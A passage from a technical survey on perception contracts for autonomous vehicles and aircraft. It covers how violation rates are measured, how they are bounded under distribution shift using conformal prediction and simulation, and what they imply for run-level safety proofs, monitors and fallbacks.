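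In the quadcopter experiment, the delay was a real perception error because the program used the motion capture pose to locate the pad. The quadcopter would have flown to the wrong place. If the experiment had used motion capture only to score the estimates, the same offset would have raised the measured violation rate without affecting the flight.

Where the reference error has a known upper limit, researchers can report the violation rate as a range. Suppose the contract allows an error of 5 cm and the reference is accurate to within 1 cm. An output with a measured error below 4 cm certainly conforms, and one above 6 cm certainly violates the contract. If 970 of 1,000 outputs are below 4 cm, 10 are above 6 cm and 20 lie between, the violation rate in the sample is between 1% and 3%. This range does not include the uncertainty from the sample size.

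### Flights without ground truth

Miao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had no motion capture for *FalconWing*. Their 150-gram aeroplane carries a 9-gram camera and lands in a hall 40 metres long. They estimated its pose from recorded images, using a large printed marker when it was close enough to detect and a neural network trained for the hall otherwise. In their evaluation, the network's average position error was 42 cm, which is too large for its estimates to serve as the reference for checking a contract that limits errors to a few centimetres.

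They measured the outcome of each flight instead. They coated the landing gear with powder and read the touchdown point from the marks on the runway, which was 2 metres wide. Eight of ten landings succeeded. Both failures began with the nose pointing steeply down, and the video flickered. The paper gives an average distance of 41 cm from the centreline, but the eight successful landings in its table average 51 cm. Counting the two failed landings as zero gives the lower figure.

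Powder marks show where the aeroplane touched down, but not whether its perception was correct during the approach. Miao, Cui and colleagues listed this lack of ground truth as a limitation and were installing a motion capture system.

Two independent observers can provide some of the missing information. Suppose each observer's contract requires its estimate to be within a distance r of the true position. If the two estimates are more than 2r apart, at least one must be off by more than r and so violate its contract. The share of images with such a disagreement therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two violation rates. If that share is 4%, at least one observer violates its contract on 2% or more of the images tested. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the contracts hold, since glare or a flickering picture can mislead both observers in the same direction.

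Fixed markers at surveyed positions can supply true positions for part of a flight. They should be invisible to the observer under test, for example by being in view only of a second camera that faces backwards. Otherwise the observer may do better near the markers than elsewhere, and the measured violation rate would apply only to places with markers.

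## Carrying an estimate over to new conditions

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution D stays the same after deployment. To apply a measured violation rate to a new season, airport or camera, engineers need some data from the new conditions or an assumption about how much those conditions differ from the old ones, and usually they need both.

Let P be the old distribution of states and environments, Q the new one, and V the set of cases where the observer's output lies outside the contract. The observer and the contract stay the same, so V is the same under both distributions. The violation rate is P(V) under the old distribution and Q(V) under the new one.

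### Two limits on the increase

Suppose that no event is more than B times as probable under Q as under P. V is itself an event, so

Q(V) ≤ B · P(V).

For B = 5, a violation rate of 1% becomes at most 5%.

The second limit uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Since V is one of these events,

Q(V) ≤ P(V) + d.

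For d = 0.1, a violation rate of 1% becomes at most 11%. Nobody can tighten either limit without knowing where the violations occur, because all the added probability might fall on V.

In the first section's example of clear and foggy images, the violation rate rises from 4.9% to 20.5% when the share of fog grows from 10% to 50%. Fog becomes five times as common, so the first limit is 5 × 4.9% = 24.5%. The distance d is 0.4, so the second limit is 4.9% + 40% = 44.9%. The first limit is usually lower when violations are rare, but it is useless when a very rare condition becomes many times more common, even if it stays rare. If dense fog goes from one image in 10,000 to one in 100, B is 100. For an original violation rate of 1%, the first limit is then 100%, while the second is just under 2%.

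The old rate also comes from a sample, so engineers should use its upper confidence bound in these formulas. After 300 independent images without a violation, the new rate for B = 5 is below 5% at 95% confidence. Similarly, *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a conformal prediction bound with coverage 1 − α under P has coverage of at least 1 − α − d under Q. For one fixed set of c calibration cases, the guaranteed coverage is lower by a further sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2c)) and holds with probability 1 − δ.

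### Images that the simulator never renders

Suppose 3% of real images show raindrops on the lens, which the simulator never renders. Such images have probability zero under P and 3% under Q, so no finite B exists. The second limit may still be useful, because the distance d could be as small as 0.03. But often every real image differs from the rendered ones, for example in its sensor noise. If some feature appears in all real images and in no rendered ones, d is 1 and the second limit is 100%.

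Many such differences have no effect on the observer's output. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the loss of coverage depends only on how much the distribution of errors changes. Comparing errors instead of images therefore gives a smaller d. However, measuring real errors requires labelled real data, which could also be used to count violations directly.

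Even this smaller d can be too large to give a useful limit. In the spacecraft study by Chenni and colleagues, a calibration on synthetic images with an allowed miss rate of 20% missed the true pose in 89.4% of the Sunlamp photographs. If the miss rate on synthetic images was within the allowed 20%, the two error distributions are at least 0.69 apart. At an allowed miss rate of 5%, the second limit would then be at least 74% (calculated here), although the measured miss rate was 3.2%.

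### Reweighting the old samples

If engineers know how much more or less common each condition has become, they can estimate the new rate instead of only limiting it. Importance weighting takes labelled samples from P and the ratio w = Q/P for each sample's state and environment. The estimate is the average of w over all samples, with conforming samples counted as zero:

estimated Q(V) = (sum of w over the violations) / n.

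The weighted estimate's expected value is exactly Q(V), because each condition appears in the sample with its old probability and multiplying by the weight converts that probability into the new one.

Of 1,000 images from the fog example, 100 are foggy, each with a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and 900 are clear, each with a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If 40 foggy and 9 clear images violate the contract, the estimated violation rate is (40 × 5 + 9 × 0.56)/1,000 = 20.5%.

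This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 new images, since 100 foggy images provide half of the total weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which gives 360 images here. A strict guarantee costs more. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the weighted values, but they range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, so the gap at δ = 5% grows from 4 to 19 percentage points.

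The estimate is wrong if the weights leave out something that changed. Weights for fog alone do not correct for a lower sun, and real fog may affect the observer differently from simulated fog. Conditions that never occurred under P have no samples to reweight.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, apply the same weights to the ranked errors of split conformal prediction. Covariate shift means that the inputs have a new distribution, but the relation between input and outcome is unchanged. The method has three steps:

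1. Give each calibration error the weight w of its input.
2. Add an infinite error with the weight of the new input, and scale all weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Go through the errors in ascending order until the weights add up to at least 1 − α. The error reached there is the bound.

In the earlier example with nine calibration errors, the six smallest came from mid-lane and the other three, of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.60 metres, came from the edge. The ordinary bound for α = 20% was 0.31 metres. If edge positions become twice as common relative to mid-lane ones, the total weight for a new image from the edge is 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 14. Errors up to 0.31 metres make up 10/14 of that weight, or 71%, which is below the required 80%. Errors up to 0.60 metres make up 86%, so the bound rises to 0.60 metres. If the edge became more than six times as common, the bound for such an image would be infinite.

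Coverage is then at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets and new cases. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target of 90%. After they shifted the inputs, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2% coverage over 5,000 random splits. Using the true weights raised the average to 90.8%. Coverage also varied more from split to split, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller.

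Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated the weights without any labels from the new distribution. They trained classifiers to tell new inputs from old ones. If a classifier gives an input probability c of being new, the input's weight is proportional to c/(1 − c). Coverage with these weights was 91.0%. In about 2% of cases, one of the classifiers gave c = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited c to between 0.01 and 0.99. A classifier that separates real from rendered images would give a c near 0 or 1 for almost every image, which would make the weights meaningless.

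*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the method needs both a true covariate shift and an accurate ratio, which is hard to obtain for inputs with many dimensions. When a few variables cause the shift, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest computing the weights from those variables instead. For a camera, engineers could use the position and the fog level rather than the pixels. This is valid if the same position and fog level still produce the same distribution of images. The new case's weight also depends on its true position, which a vehicle does not know, but it is safe to use the largest weight that any position could have.

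### Bounds for any shift of limited size

Robust methods need no weights, only an upper limit on the size of the shift. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift by two numbers. Every error may grow by up to ε, and in addition a share ρ of the cases may be replaced by anything at all. If F(q) is the share of old errors that are at most q, the worst possible coverage of the bound q is

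F(q − ε) − ρ.

Suppose a contract allows errors of up to 40 cm, and 97% of the old errors are at most 35 cm. With ε = 5 cm and ρ = 2%, at least 95% of outputs still conform after the shift. Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to find a bound that holds for at least 95% of outputs after the shift, by taking the error that covers 97% of the old cases and adding 5 cm. Once ρ reaches the allowed miss rate, no finite bound is possible in general.

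With ε = 0, this is the total variation limit again. The second number makes the method suitable for raindrops and other new image content, because the replaced cases need not resemble anything in the old data. Aolaritei and colleagues note that methods based on a bounded likelihood ratio exclude such cases. A small change in the image can still cause a large change in the error. To convert the image change into an error change, the method multiplies it by the steepest slope of the error function, which may be very large for a neural network.

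All of this depends on choosing ε and ρ correctly. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which predicts during operation whether a system will break its requirements, assumes a limit on the shift. In *When Environments Shift* (2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new conditions or, if there are none, from runs in the most similar known conditions.

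Rahaman and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that avoids two moving obstacles. The errors are in the predicted paths of the obstacles, not in camera perception. A generative model produces synthetic errors to match the obstacles' measured sideways speed, and the robust method adds a margin for the model's inaccuracy. With this margin, coverage stayed at the 90% target in all ten test environments. Five of these were new to the model, but four of those five lay between training environments, so the test covers interpolation much better than unfamiliar conditions.

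#### When the contract causes the shift

The new distribution can also depend on the calibration data, a case that *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls feedback covariate shift. Dixit and colleagues describe how this happens on a robot. Engineers compute an error margin from recorded runs and install it. The margin changes the paths the robot plans, so the robot sees obstacles from positions that were rare in the recorded runs.

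Calibrating on the worst sampled position in each room makes the guarantee hold whichever of those positions the robot visits, but new rooms must still come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. In 100 simulated test rooms, the share of runs in which the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space stayed below the allowed rate at every setting. When the margin was calibrated on the average position instead, the share exceeded the allowed rate at every setting.

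### Bounds that adapt during operation

Adaptive conformal methods make no assumption about the distribution and instead adjust the error bound q after every frame. In a simple version, q grows by γ(1 − α) after a miss and shrinks by γα after a frame without one. After T frames with m misses, q has changed by γ(m − αT) in total. The observed miss rate therefore exceeds α by exactly

(final q − initial q) / (γT).

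If no error is larger than 1 metre and γ is 10 cm, q cannot rise above 1.1 metres. Over 1,000 frames, the miss rate is then at most 1.1 percentage points above α, no matter how conditions change.

The next frame has no such guarantee. Suppose α is 10%, q is 20 cm, and the vehicle enters fog where every error is 80 cm. Each miss raises q by 9 cm, so there are seven misses in a row before q exceeds 80 cm. Seven misses in 1,000 frames is a rate of 0.7%, but they all come as the vehicle enters the fog, when the danger is greatest. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods because an average over time does not ensure safety at each step.

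Perception contracts raise two further difficulties. First, the method requires knowing after each frame whether the bound held. A vehicle that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check a second later, but one that estimates its own position from a camera never learns its true position. Second, if q grows beyond the largest value for which engineers proved the system safe, the outputs may conform to the contract again, but the safety proof no longer applies.

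### Combining a few real images with many simulated ones

Engineers can use a small labelled sample from the new conditions to correct an estimate from simulation, instead of assuming a limit on the estimate's error. This technique is called prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robot tests, and the same steps would work for a violation rate.

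Suppose a team takes 100 real images at randomly chosen positions, measures the true positions, and renders a simulated twin of each image. The observer processes both versions:

| | Simulated twin conforms | Simulated twin violates |
|---|---|---|
| Real image conforms | 91 | 1 |
| Real image violates | 4 | 4 |

The violation rate is 8% for the real images and 5% for their twins. The team renders 10,000 more images from the same distribution of scenes and finds a violation rate of 6%. The simulated rate was 3 percentage points too low on the pairs, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%. Averaged over many such samples, this estimate is correct however poor the simulator is.

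The real images alone give an estimate of 8% with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The team would need about 148 real images to reach that precision without simulation (calculated here).

#### Why the errors have to match case by case

If the rates are still 8% and 5% but all five simulated violations occur on images where the real output conforms, the simulator is just as accurate on average. However, the standard error rises to 3.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. The correction averages the differences within pairs, and these vary less than the real results only if simulated and real violations tend to occur on the same images. A simulator whose violation rate is consistently half the real one can therefore be more useful than one that matches the real rate but produces violations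 on different images.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid the loss by giving the simulated results a weight that depends on their correlation r with the real ones. With n pairs, k additional simulations and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − r² · k/(k + n)) · (variance of one real result) / n.

Even with unlimited simulation, the variance falls only by a fraction r². In the example, r is 0.61, so simulation can reduce the number of real images needed by at most 37%.

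The robot tests show how much depends on r:

| Test | Real trials with a simulated twin | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through intersections (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | as precise as 807 real trials |
| Robot arm, one-task controller (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% of real trials saved |
| Robot arm, general controller, four object positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% saved |
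| Robot arm, general controller, three object positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Four-legged robot (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

The driving simulator reconstructs each scene from the recording of the real drive, which probably explains the very high correlation. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. The correlation rose to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only 6%. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so this reduction is equivalent to running about 6% more real tests, not the 38% Luo and colleagues give.

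All these tests measured quantities such as task success or the distance to other cars, not conformance.

#### Limits of the method

A confidence bound for the corrected estimate must account for how little the differences vary. Hoeffding's inequality ignores this, and because a difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, it gives a gap twice as wide as for the real images alone. Badithela and colleagues use a tighter bound based on betting, which is valid for any sample size. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses betting to combine simulated and real results directly. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends this to bounds that stay valid whenever the tester decides to stop.

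Simulation adds little when violations are very rare. If 300 real outputs and their simulated counterparts all conform, real violations that the simulator misses could still occur in up to 1% of cases at 95% confidence, and running more simulations cannot lower that figure.

The real and simulated scenes must also be random samples from the distribution of interest. Luo and colleagues warn that test drives often concentrate on interesting or dangerous situations. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 real objects but took the additional simulated ones from an existing collection, so their guarantee assumes that both sets represent the same range of objects.

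Work from 2026 has mostly made the pairs easier to produce or improved how they are chosen. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) builds the simulated twins with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) selects which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test within a limit of 100 real trials. Some researchers replace the simulator with a model that generates video of what the robot would see. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that such models also need validation against paired real outcomes, and cites a study with more than 1,600 real trials.

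### Detecting a shift without labels

A vehicle in use has images but no true positions. It can still check whether the images look like the old ones. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* suggests monitoring conformal p-values, which need no labels if the score depends only on the image. Engineers choose a measure of how unusual an image is, for example its distance from the most similar training image, and compute it for N calibration images. The p-value of a new image is

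(1 + number of calibration images at least as unusual) / (N + 1).

If conditions have not shifted, no more than 5% of new images have a p-value of 5% or less. If 20% of recent images have p-values that low, the conditions have probably changed. A single low value is weak evidence of a change, because at 60 images per second, an alarm threshold of 0.1% would cause a false alarm about every 17 seconds. Successive frames are also similar, so one unusual scene can produce many low values.

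Such an alarm means that the images have changed, but the violation rate may have stayed the same, risen or fallen. New advertising beside the road can set off the alarm without affecting the lane estimate. Violations can also rise without an alarm. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the camera buffer of their quadcopter, the errors came from the timing of the images rather than their content, so a check of individual images would have missed the problem. No label-free method can rule out this kind of failure, because the same images and outputs can occur with different true positions.

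Some label-free signals prove violations. In the spacecraft study, every empty set of poses was a violation. At an allowed miss rate of 10%, the set was empty for 11.6% of the Lightbox and 15.9% of the Sunlamp photographs (calculated here from the published rates). Chenni and colleagues could therefore have seen, without knowing any true poses, that the contract missed its target on these photographs. The share of empty sets is only a lower limit on the violation rate, which was 19.6% for Lightbox and 34.0% for Sunlamp.

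An upper limit requires labels from the new conditions, and an alarm can indicate when to collect them. The safety argument should cover what the vehicle should do until those labels are available.

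## What a nonzero violation rate does to the safety claim

A safety proof built on a perception contract assumes that every perception output during a run lies inside the set the contract allows. One violation in a state the vehicle can reach makes this assumption false, so the proof no longer covers the run, although the vehicle may still be safe.

In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta simulate highway driving with InterFuser, an off-the-shelf driving program, and check separate contracts for the whole car, its perception and its control. The perception contract limits the error in another car's position along the road to 2 metres. They consider three explanations for a run in which perception violates its contract but the car as a whole satisfies its own. Perception may have a real fault that did no harm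 this time, the contract may be stricter than safety requires, or a constant such as a safety margin may have the wrong value. A crash in a run where every component satisfied its contract should be impossible, so it would mean there is a mistake in the model.

A violation rate is therefore not a failure rate. Hsieh and colleagues warn against interpreting their precision figures as "a probability of system-level safety". Precision is a share of single outputs, whereas safety depends on a whole run, so that interpretation would be wrong even if the sampled conditions matched real driving. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, likewise note that such guarantees do not turn into a probability that the overall system is safe.

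### A soundness theorem with a missing condition

In their 2025 paper on aircraft landing, Li and colleagues make exact conformance part of the definition of a contract. Their statistical result is much weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted contract's conformance reaches a chosen target, which may be well below 100%. Yet their soundness theorem states unconditionally that the algorithm returns a contract that meets this definition.

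The fitting data contradict the theorem as written. If the quantile regression is set to a 91% target, about 9% of the recorded outputs lie outside M(x), and each is a counterexample to exact conformance.

The algorithm does establish that the loop with M is correct, because it stops only when the computer check of that loop succeeds. In 2023, Li and colleagues limited the corresponding theorem to this claim and added that the real system is safe if exact conformance also holds. The 2025 theorem would be sound if it were worded the same way. It would then guarantee convergence for an aircraft whose outputs all come from M, but for the real aircraft it would guarantee only a minimum share of conforming outputs under the distribution D.

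### The first violation

A useful claim about the real system still holds if violations are rare enough. Suppose the contract is correct and the run starts in a permitted state. Until the first violation, every output lies in M(x), so the run is also a possible run of the loop with M. The vehicle can therefore leave the safe region R only after a violation.

Let q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities that the output at each step violates the contract, over closed-loop runs with random starts and environments. For a run of T steps,

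P(vehicle leaves R) ≤ P(at least one violation) ≤ q₀ + q₁ + … + q₍T₋₁₎.

The second inequality is the union bound, so it holds however strongly the violations depend on each other. The sum on the right is the average number of violations per run. Geng and colleagues prove their main theorem with the same argument, that a state outside the computed sets implies an earlier error above its bound.

The probabilities must be for the states the vehicle visits under its own controller, so a rate from uniformly sampled states can't be used, however large the sample. The middle term, the probability of at least one violation, does not depend on what happens after the first violation. If one bad estimate pushes the car into a position where perception keeps failing, the later failures increase the sum but not the middle term.

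The bound is useless for the landing system of Li and colleagues. The 30 test landings had 410 violations in 30,000 outputs, a rate of 1.4%. At about 1,000 steps per landing, the expected number of violations is 13.7, so the bound is 13.7, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. All 30 landings were nonetheless safe, which on its own supports a success rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. This count is much stronger evidence here than the contract with its violation rate.

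### When violations come in bursts

The average number of violations does not determine how many runs are free of them. The table's values are calculated here on the assumption that violations come in bursts of equal length that start at random times. The rate stays at 410 in 30,000, and only the burst length changes.

| Length of each burst | Bursts per 1,000-step run, on average | Runs without any violation |
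|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 13.7 | about 1 in a million |
| 10 steps | 1.37 | 25% |
| 100 steps | 0.137 | 87% |
| The whole run | 0.0137 | 98.6% |

If every run contained 13 or 14 violations, no run would be clean. The same violation rate could therefore occur with any share of clean runs from zero to 98.6%.

In the landing study, one of the 30 runs left the computed reachable set, so at most 29 were free of violations. Listing the number of violations in each run would narrow that range without new simulations.

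At a given violation rate, more runs are free of violations when the violations come in long bursts, but the runs with bursts are more dangerous. A controller can often correct a single wrong estimate at the next step, whereas a hundred wrong estimates in a row may steer the aircraft steadily off its path.

For the union bound over 1,000 steps to be 1%, the average violation rate has to be 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming that rate at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent outputs with no violations. Outputs from the same landing are not independent, so the test would need one output from each of about 300,000 landings.

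### Counting whole runs

Testers can avoid this by counting runs instead of outputs. They classify each run as clean or not, and directly estimate the probability that a run contains at least one violation. If 299 independent runs are all clean, this probability is below 1% at 95% confidence. The runs contain about 300,000 outputs, and the bound holds however the outputs within a run depend on each other.

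The result holds for the tested run length, controller and distribution of conditions. A run twice as long has more opportunities for a violation, so engineers cannot reuse the figure for it.

A more basic objection is that the same runs show directly whether the vehicle stayed safe. Every unsafe run contains a violation, so unsafe runs cannot outnumber runs with violations. In the landing study, the 95% upper limit is 9.5% for unsafe landings and 15% for landings that leave the reachable set. The number of landings with violations is unknown, so their limit could be anywhere from 15% to 100% (calculated here). A team that only wants a failure probability for the tested conditions gets the tightest bound by counting failures.

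Contract violations are more frequent than crashes, so they can reveal a weak spot before a crash occurs. A contract also lets engineers say something about a controller they have not yet run, which a count of failures does not. If perception violates the contract with probability at most q in every region, the violation probabilities over T steps sum to at most T·q, whichever regions the vehicle passes through. This bound requires the test images in each region to resemble those the vehicle will encounter there.

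Current regional tests are far too small for that purpose. Even if all 300 test images in a region of Hsieh and colleagues' grid had conformed, the violation rate there could still be as high as 0.77% at δ = 10%. At ten steps per second, that rate summed over the steps would reach 1 after 13 seconds of driving (calculated here).

### Conformal bounds for whole runs

Two papers from 2025 build the run-level guarantee into the contract. Waite and colleagues published the method in February and Geng and colleagues extended it in December. Both papers test it on the simulated car in the valley. The method works as follows:

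1. A search algorithm divides the positions into regions. It prefers divisions that give small error bounds in regions the car visits often and at early steps, since early uncertainty grows over the rest of the run.
2. Conformal prediction turns the largest errors of the calibration runs in each region into one error bound per region.
3. A program called Verisig starts from the permitted initial states and computes all states that the car can reach while its errors stay within the bounds.

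The regions' allowed miss rates, which are all equal in the February paper, add up to 5%, so by the union bound at least 95% of runs have no violation anywhere. By the first-violation argument, these runs stay inside the computed reachable sets.

The February results show what the regions contribute. Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, and a smaller reachable set makes safety easier to prove.

| Error bound | Largest width of a reachable set | Average computing time |
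|---|---|---|
| One bound for all positions | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven regions from the best search | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
| A separate bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |

With a single error bound, the car could be almost anywhere on half of the track. Errors depend strongly on position, so separate bounds for each region are much tighter. They also slow the computation, because Verisig has to analyze both cases separately whenever a reachable set overlaps two regions.

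The widths in the table apply to starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, but the calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45. A 5% miss rate over the whole range could be as high as 25% in the middle fifth if all the misses came from there (calculated here). Waite and colleagues also computed reachable sets for the full range with their best method, and these were smaller than the time-based method's at every step.

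In December, Geng and colleagues allowed unequal shares, which reduced the total width of the reachable sets by at most 4%, and not at all with seven regions. They also tuned the time-based method on more runs, which reduced its largest width to 0.177. The regional method still did better but took about 256 hours of computation instead of 48.

On the small racing car, regional bounds lose nearly all their advantage over time-based ones. The proof guarantees that the car stays at least 21.1 cm from the walls with regional bounds and 20.0 cm with time-based ones. This car always steers fully left or fully right, so each uncertain estimate can split the computation into two cases. Geng and colleagues merge similar cases to limit their number. With a limit of 25 cases, the computation took 49 hours, but the guaranteed distance fell to 9.0 cm. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and the distance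 was 20.95 cm. Higher limits brought no further gain.

The main drawback is that the guarantee leaves 5% of runs uncovered. With seven regions and equal shares, lowering this to 1% requires at least 699 calibration runs, and lowering it to one in a million requires about 7 million (calculated here). Here too, counting failures gives a tighter limit on their probability, and 1,500 safe runs would put it below 0.2%. The reachable sets are also useful because they show where the vehicle may be at each step, and Waite and colleagues suggest using them for monitoring and for planning around other vehicles.

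### Giving each error a probability

The first-violation argument treats every violation as a potential disaster. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead calculate what each error does to the vehicle, using the kind of frequency model that Watson and colleagues later built for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. They divide TaxiNet's outputs into a few classes and estimate the probabilities from 11,108 labelled images. For the heading, these are:

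| True heading class | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, 30% of the heading estimates are wrong. Under a contract that allows only the correct class, the expected number of violations would exceed 1 after four steps. The probabilistic model can still produce a meaningful result, because a wrong estimate changes only the next steering command. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row of the true class, applies the controller's command and moves the aircraft. The program PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns by more than 35°.

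The table entries come from finite samples, so they are uncertain too. None of the 2,101 images with true class 1 led to an estimate of 2, so this error has probability zero in the simple model, but its true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence (calculated here). Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use the tool FACT, which converts the counts into a confidence interval for the safety probability.

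This approach assumes that the error at each step is independent of the errors before it. Real errors persist while the light or road surface stays the same, and the earlier example of bright and dark taxiways shows that ignoring this can understate the probability of a run of errors severalfold. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that distance and heading errors are independent of each other, that the images are representative, and that conditions do not change.

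Peper and colleagues relax the last assumption. They criticise perception contracts for relying on rigid error bounds that may fail in a new environment. A program finds the highest failure probability, β, compatible with the confidence intervals in their model. They then use data from the new environment to calculate a probability, 1 − γ, that the intervals still hold there.

The result is a nested guarantee: with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. To combine the two numbers, one has to assume that the system may always fail when the model does not hold. The overall failure probability is then at most

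(1 − γ)·β + γ.

If β is 1% and the model holds with probability 78%, this comes to 22.8%. A very small β helps little while there is still a large chance that the model does not hold.

### Proofs that tolerate some violations

Engineers can also prove that the system stays safe despite a limited number of violations. Researchers in real-time control use the term "weakly hard constraint" for such a limit, which allows at most m failures in any k consecutive steps.

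The simplified car from the first section shows how such a proof works. The car has to stay within 1 metre of the lane centre, halves its estimated distance at each step, and may drift 0.3 metres in the wind. Suppose that the contract allows errors of up to 0.2 metres and that no violation exceeds 0.5 metres. If the car is d metres from the centre, its next distance is at most

- 0.5·d + 0.4 after a conforming output
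- 0.5·d + 0.55 after a violation.

From anywhere in the lane, a conforming output brings the car to within 0.9 metres of the centre. A violation can then take it to 1 metre at most, so the car stays in its lane as long as two violations never occur in a row. Two consecutive violations could move it from 0.8 metres to 0.95 and then to 1.025 metres, which is outside the lane.

If violations were independent, a safety argument that fails only after two violations in a row could tolerate a much higher violation rate. At a rate of 1.37%, the chance of two in a row somewhere in 1,000 steps is at most 19%, whereas the bound on the chance of at least one violation is 13.7, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. A violation rate of about 1 in 300 would be enough to keep the bound at 1%, instead of 1 in 100,000. But if half of all violations are followed by another, the expected number of such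 pairs is 6.8 per run, and the bound again exceeds 1 (all figures calculated here). Test reports would therefore have to count consecutive violations directly.

Tolerating occasional larger errors also requires a tighter limit on the other outputs. A contract that must hold at every step can allow this car errors of up to 0.4 metres. A contract that allows occasional errors of up to 0.5 metres must limit the other errors to 0.2 metres, so more outputs will count as violations. A single error above 0.5 metres can still invalidate the proof.

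Li and colleagues' 2025 landing contracts have some tolerance of this kind, although their theorem does not use it. Their proof relies on a function V that measures the aircraft's distance from its intended path. Outside a target area with a radius of about 3.6 metres, V decreases whenever the output conforms. So after a violation, V starts to decrease again once the outputs conform, provided the aircraft is still in the region where the check succeeded.

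However, Li and colleagues require V to decrease by only 0.001 per second. If a burst of violations pushes the aircraft from 3.6 to 3.87 metres off its path, V rises by 1, and the proof guarantees a return only within 1,000 seconds, but the whole approach takes 230 seconds (calculated here). The real aircraft probably recovers much faster, but proving that it recovers in time would require a faster guaranteed decrease and probably a tighter contract.

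### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor checks for signs of a violation during operation so that the vehicle can switch to a fallback, such as aborting the landing or stopping.

A monitor can check whether successive estimates are compatible without knowing the true state. In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed using preimages of the contract to detect an imminent breach of the safety requirement. The same sets can reveal contract violations. Suppose that the simplified car's contract allows errors of up to 0.4 metres, and that the car's last position and steering put it between −0.2 and 0.3 metres. If the next estimate is 1.0 metre, the contract holds only if the true position is between 0.6 and 1.4 metres. These ranges do not overlap, so the current output or an earlier one must have violated the contract. The check can miss violations, because an estimate of 0.6 metres would pass even if the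 car were at −0.1 metres, which is an error of 0.7 metres.

Păsăreanu and colleagues check the network itself. They extract rules from TaxiNet that should identify images on which it is likely to be accurate, and 82.1% of their images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. If images were independent, a limit of three failures would cause an abort in one decision in 174, and 44% of taxi runs with 100 decisions would contain an abort. A limit of five would reduce the share of runs with an abort to 1.8% (calculated here). Successive images are not independent, so aborts would probably be more common than calculated.

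Monitors also have to catch nearly all violations. A first-violation bound of 1% over 1,000 steps allows only one undetected violation in 100,000 outputs, so at the landing system's violation rate of 1.37%, the monitor has to catch 99.93% of violations. Confirming this takes about 4,100 independent violations, all detected, and therefore about 300,000 outputs (calculated here). A perception system with no violations would need the same number, so a monitor can lower the risk but does not reduce the testing needed to show that the risk is low.

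The vehicle also has to stay safe from the first violation until the fallback takes effect, and a violation-tolerant proof shows how long that interval can be. The simplified car can tolerate one bad estimate, so its monitor has to act before a second.

The fallback should not depend on the perception that has just failed. For example, an aircraft can climb away using its altimeter and gyroscopes. A correction based on the same camera image still depends on the failed perception, and it has its own violation rate. In the 12 car-following scenarios that Miao and colleagues' correction failed to rescue, the predicted set did not contain the true state.

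Some controllers respond gradually instead of switching. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2026) compute the uncertainty of perception on unfamiliar sensor data and use it to adapt the safety limits on the controller's commands. The controller then has options between using an image as is and aborting, but the method works only if the computed uncertainty rises when the perception error does.

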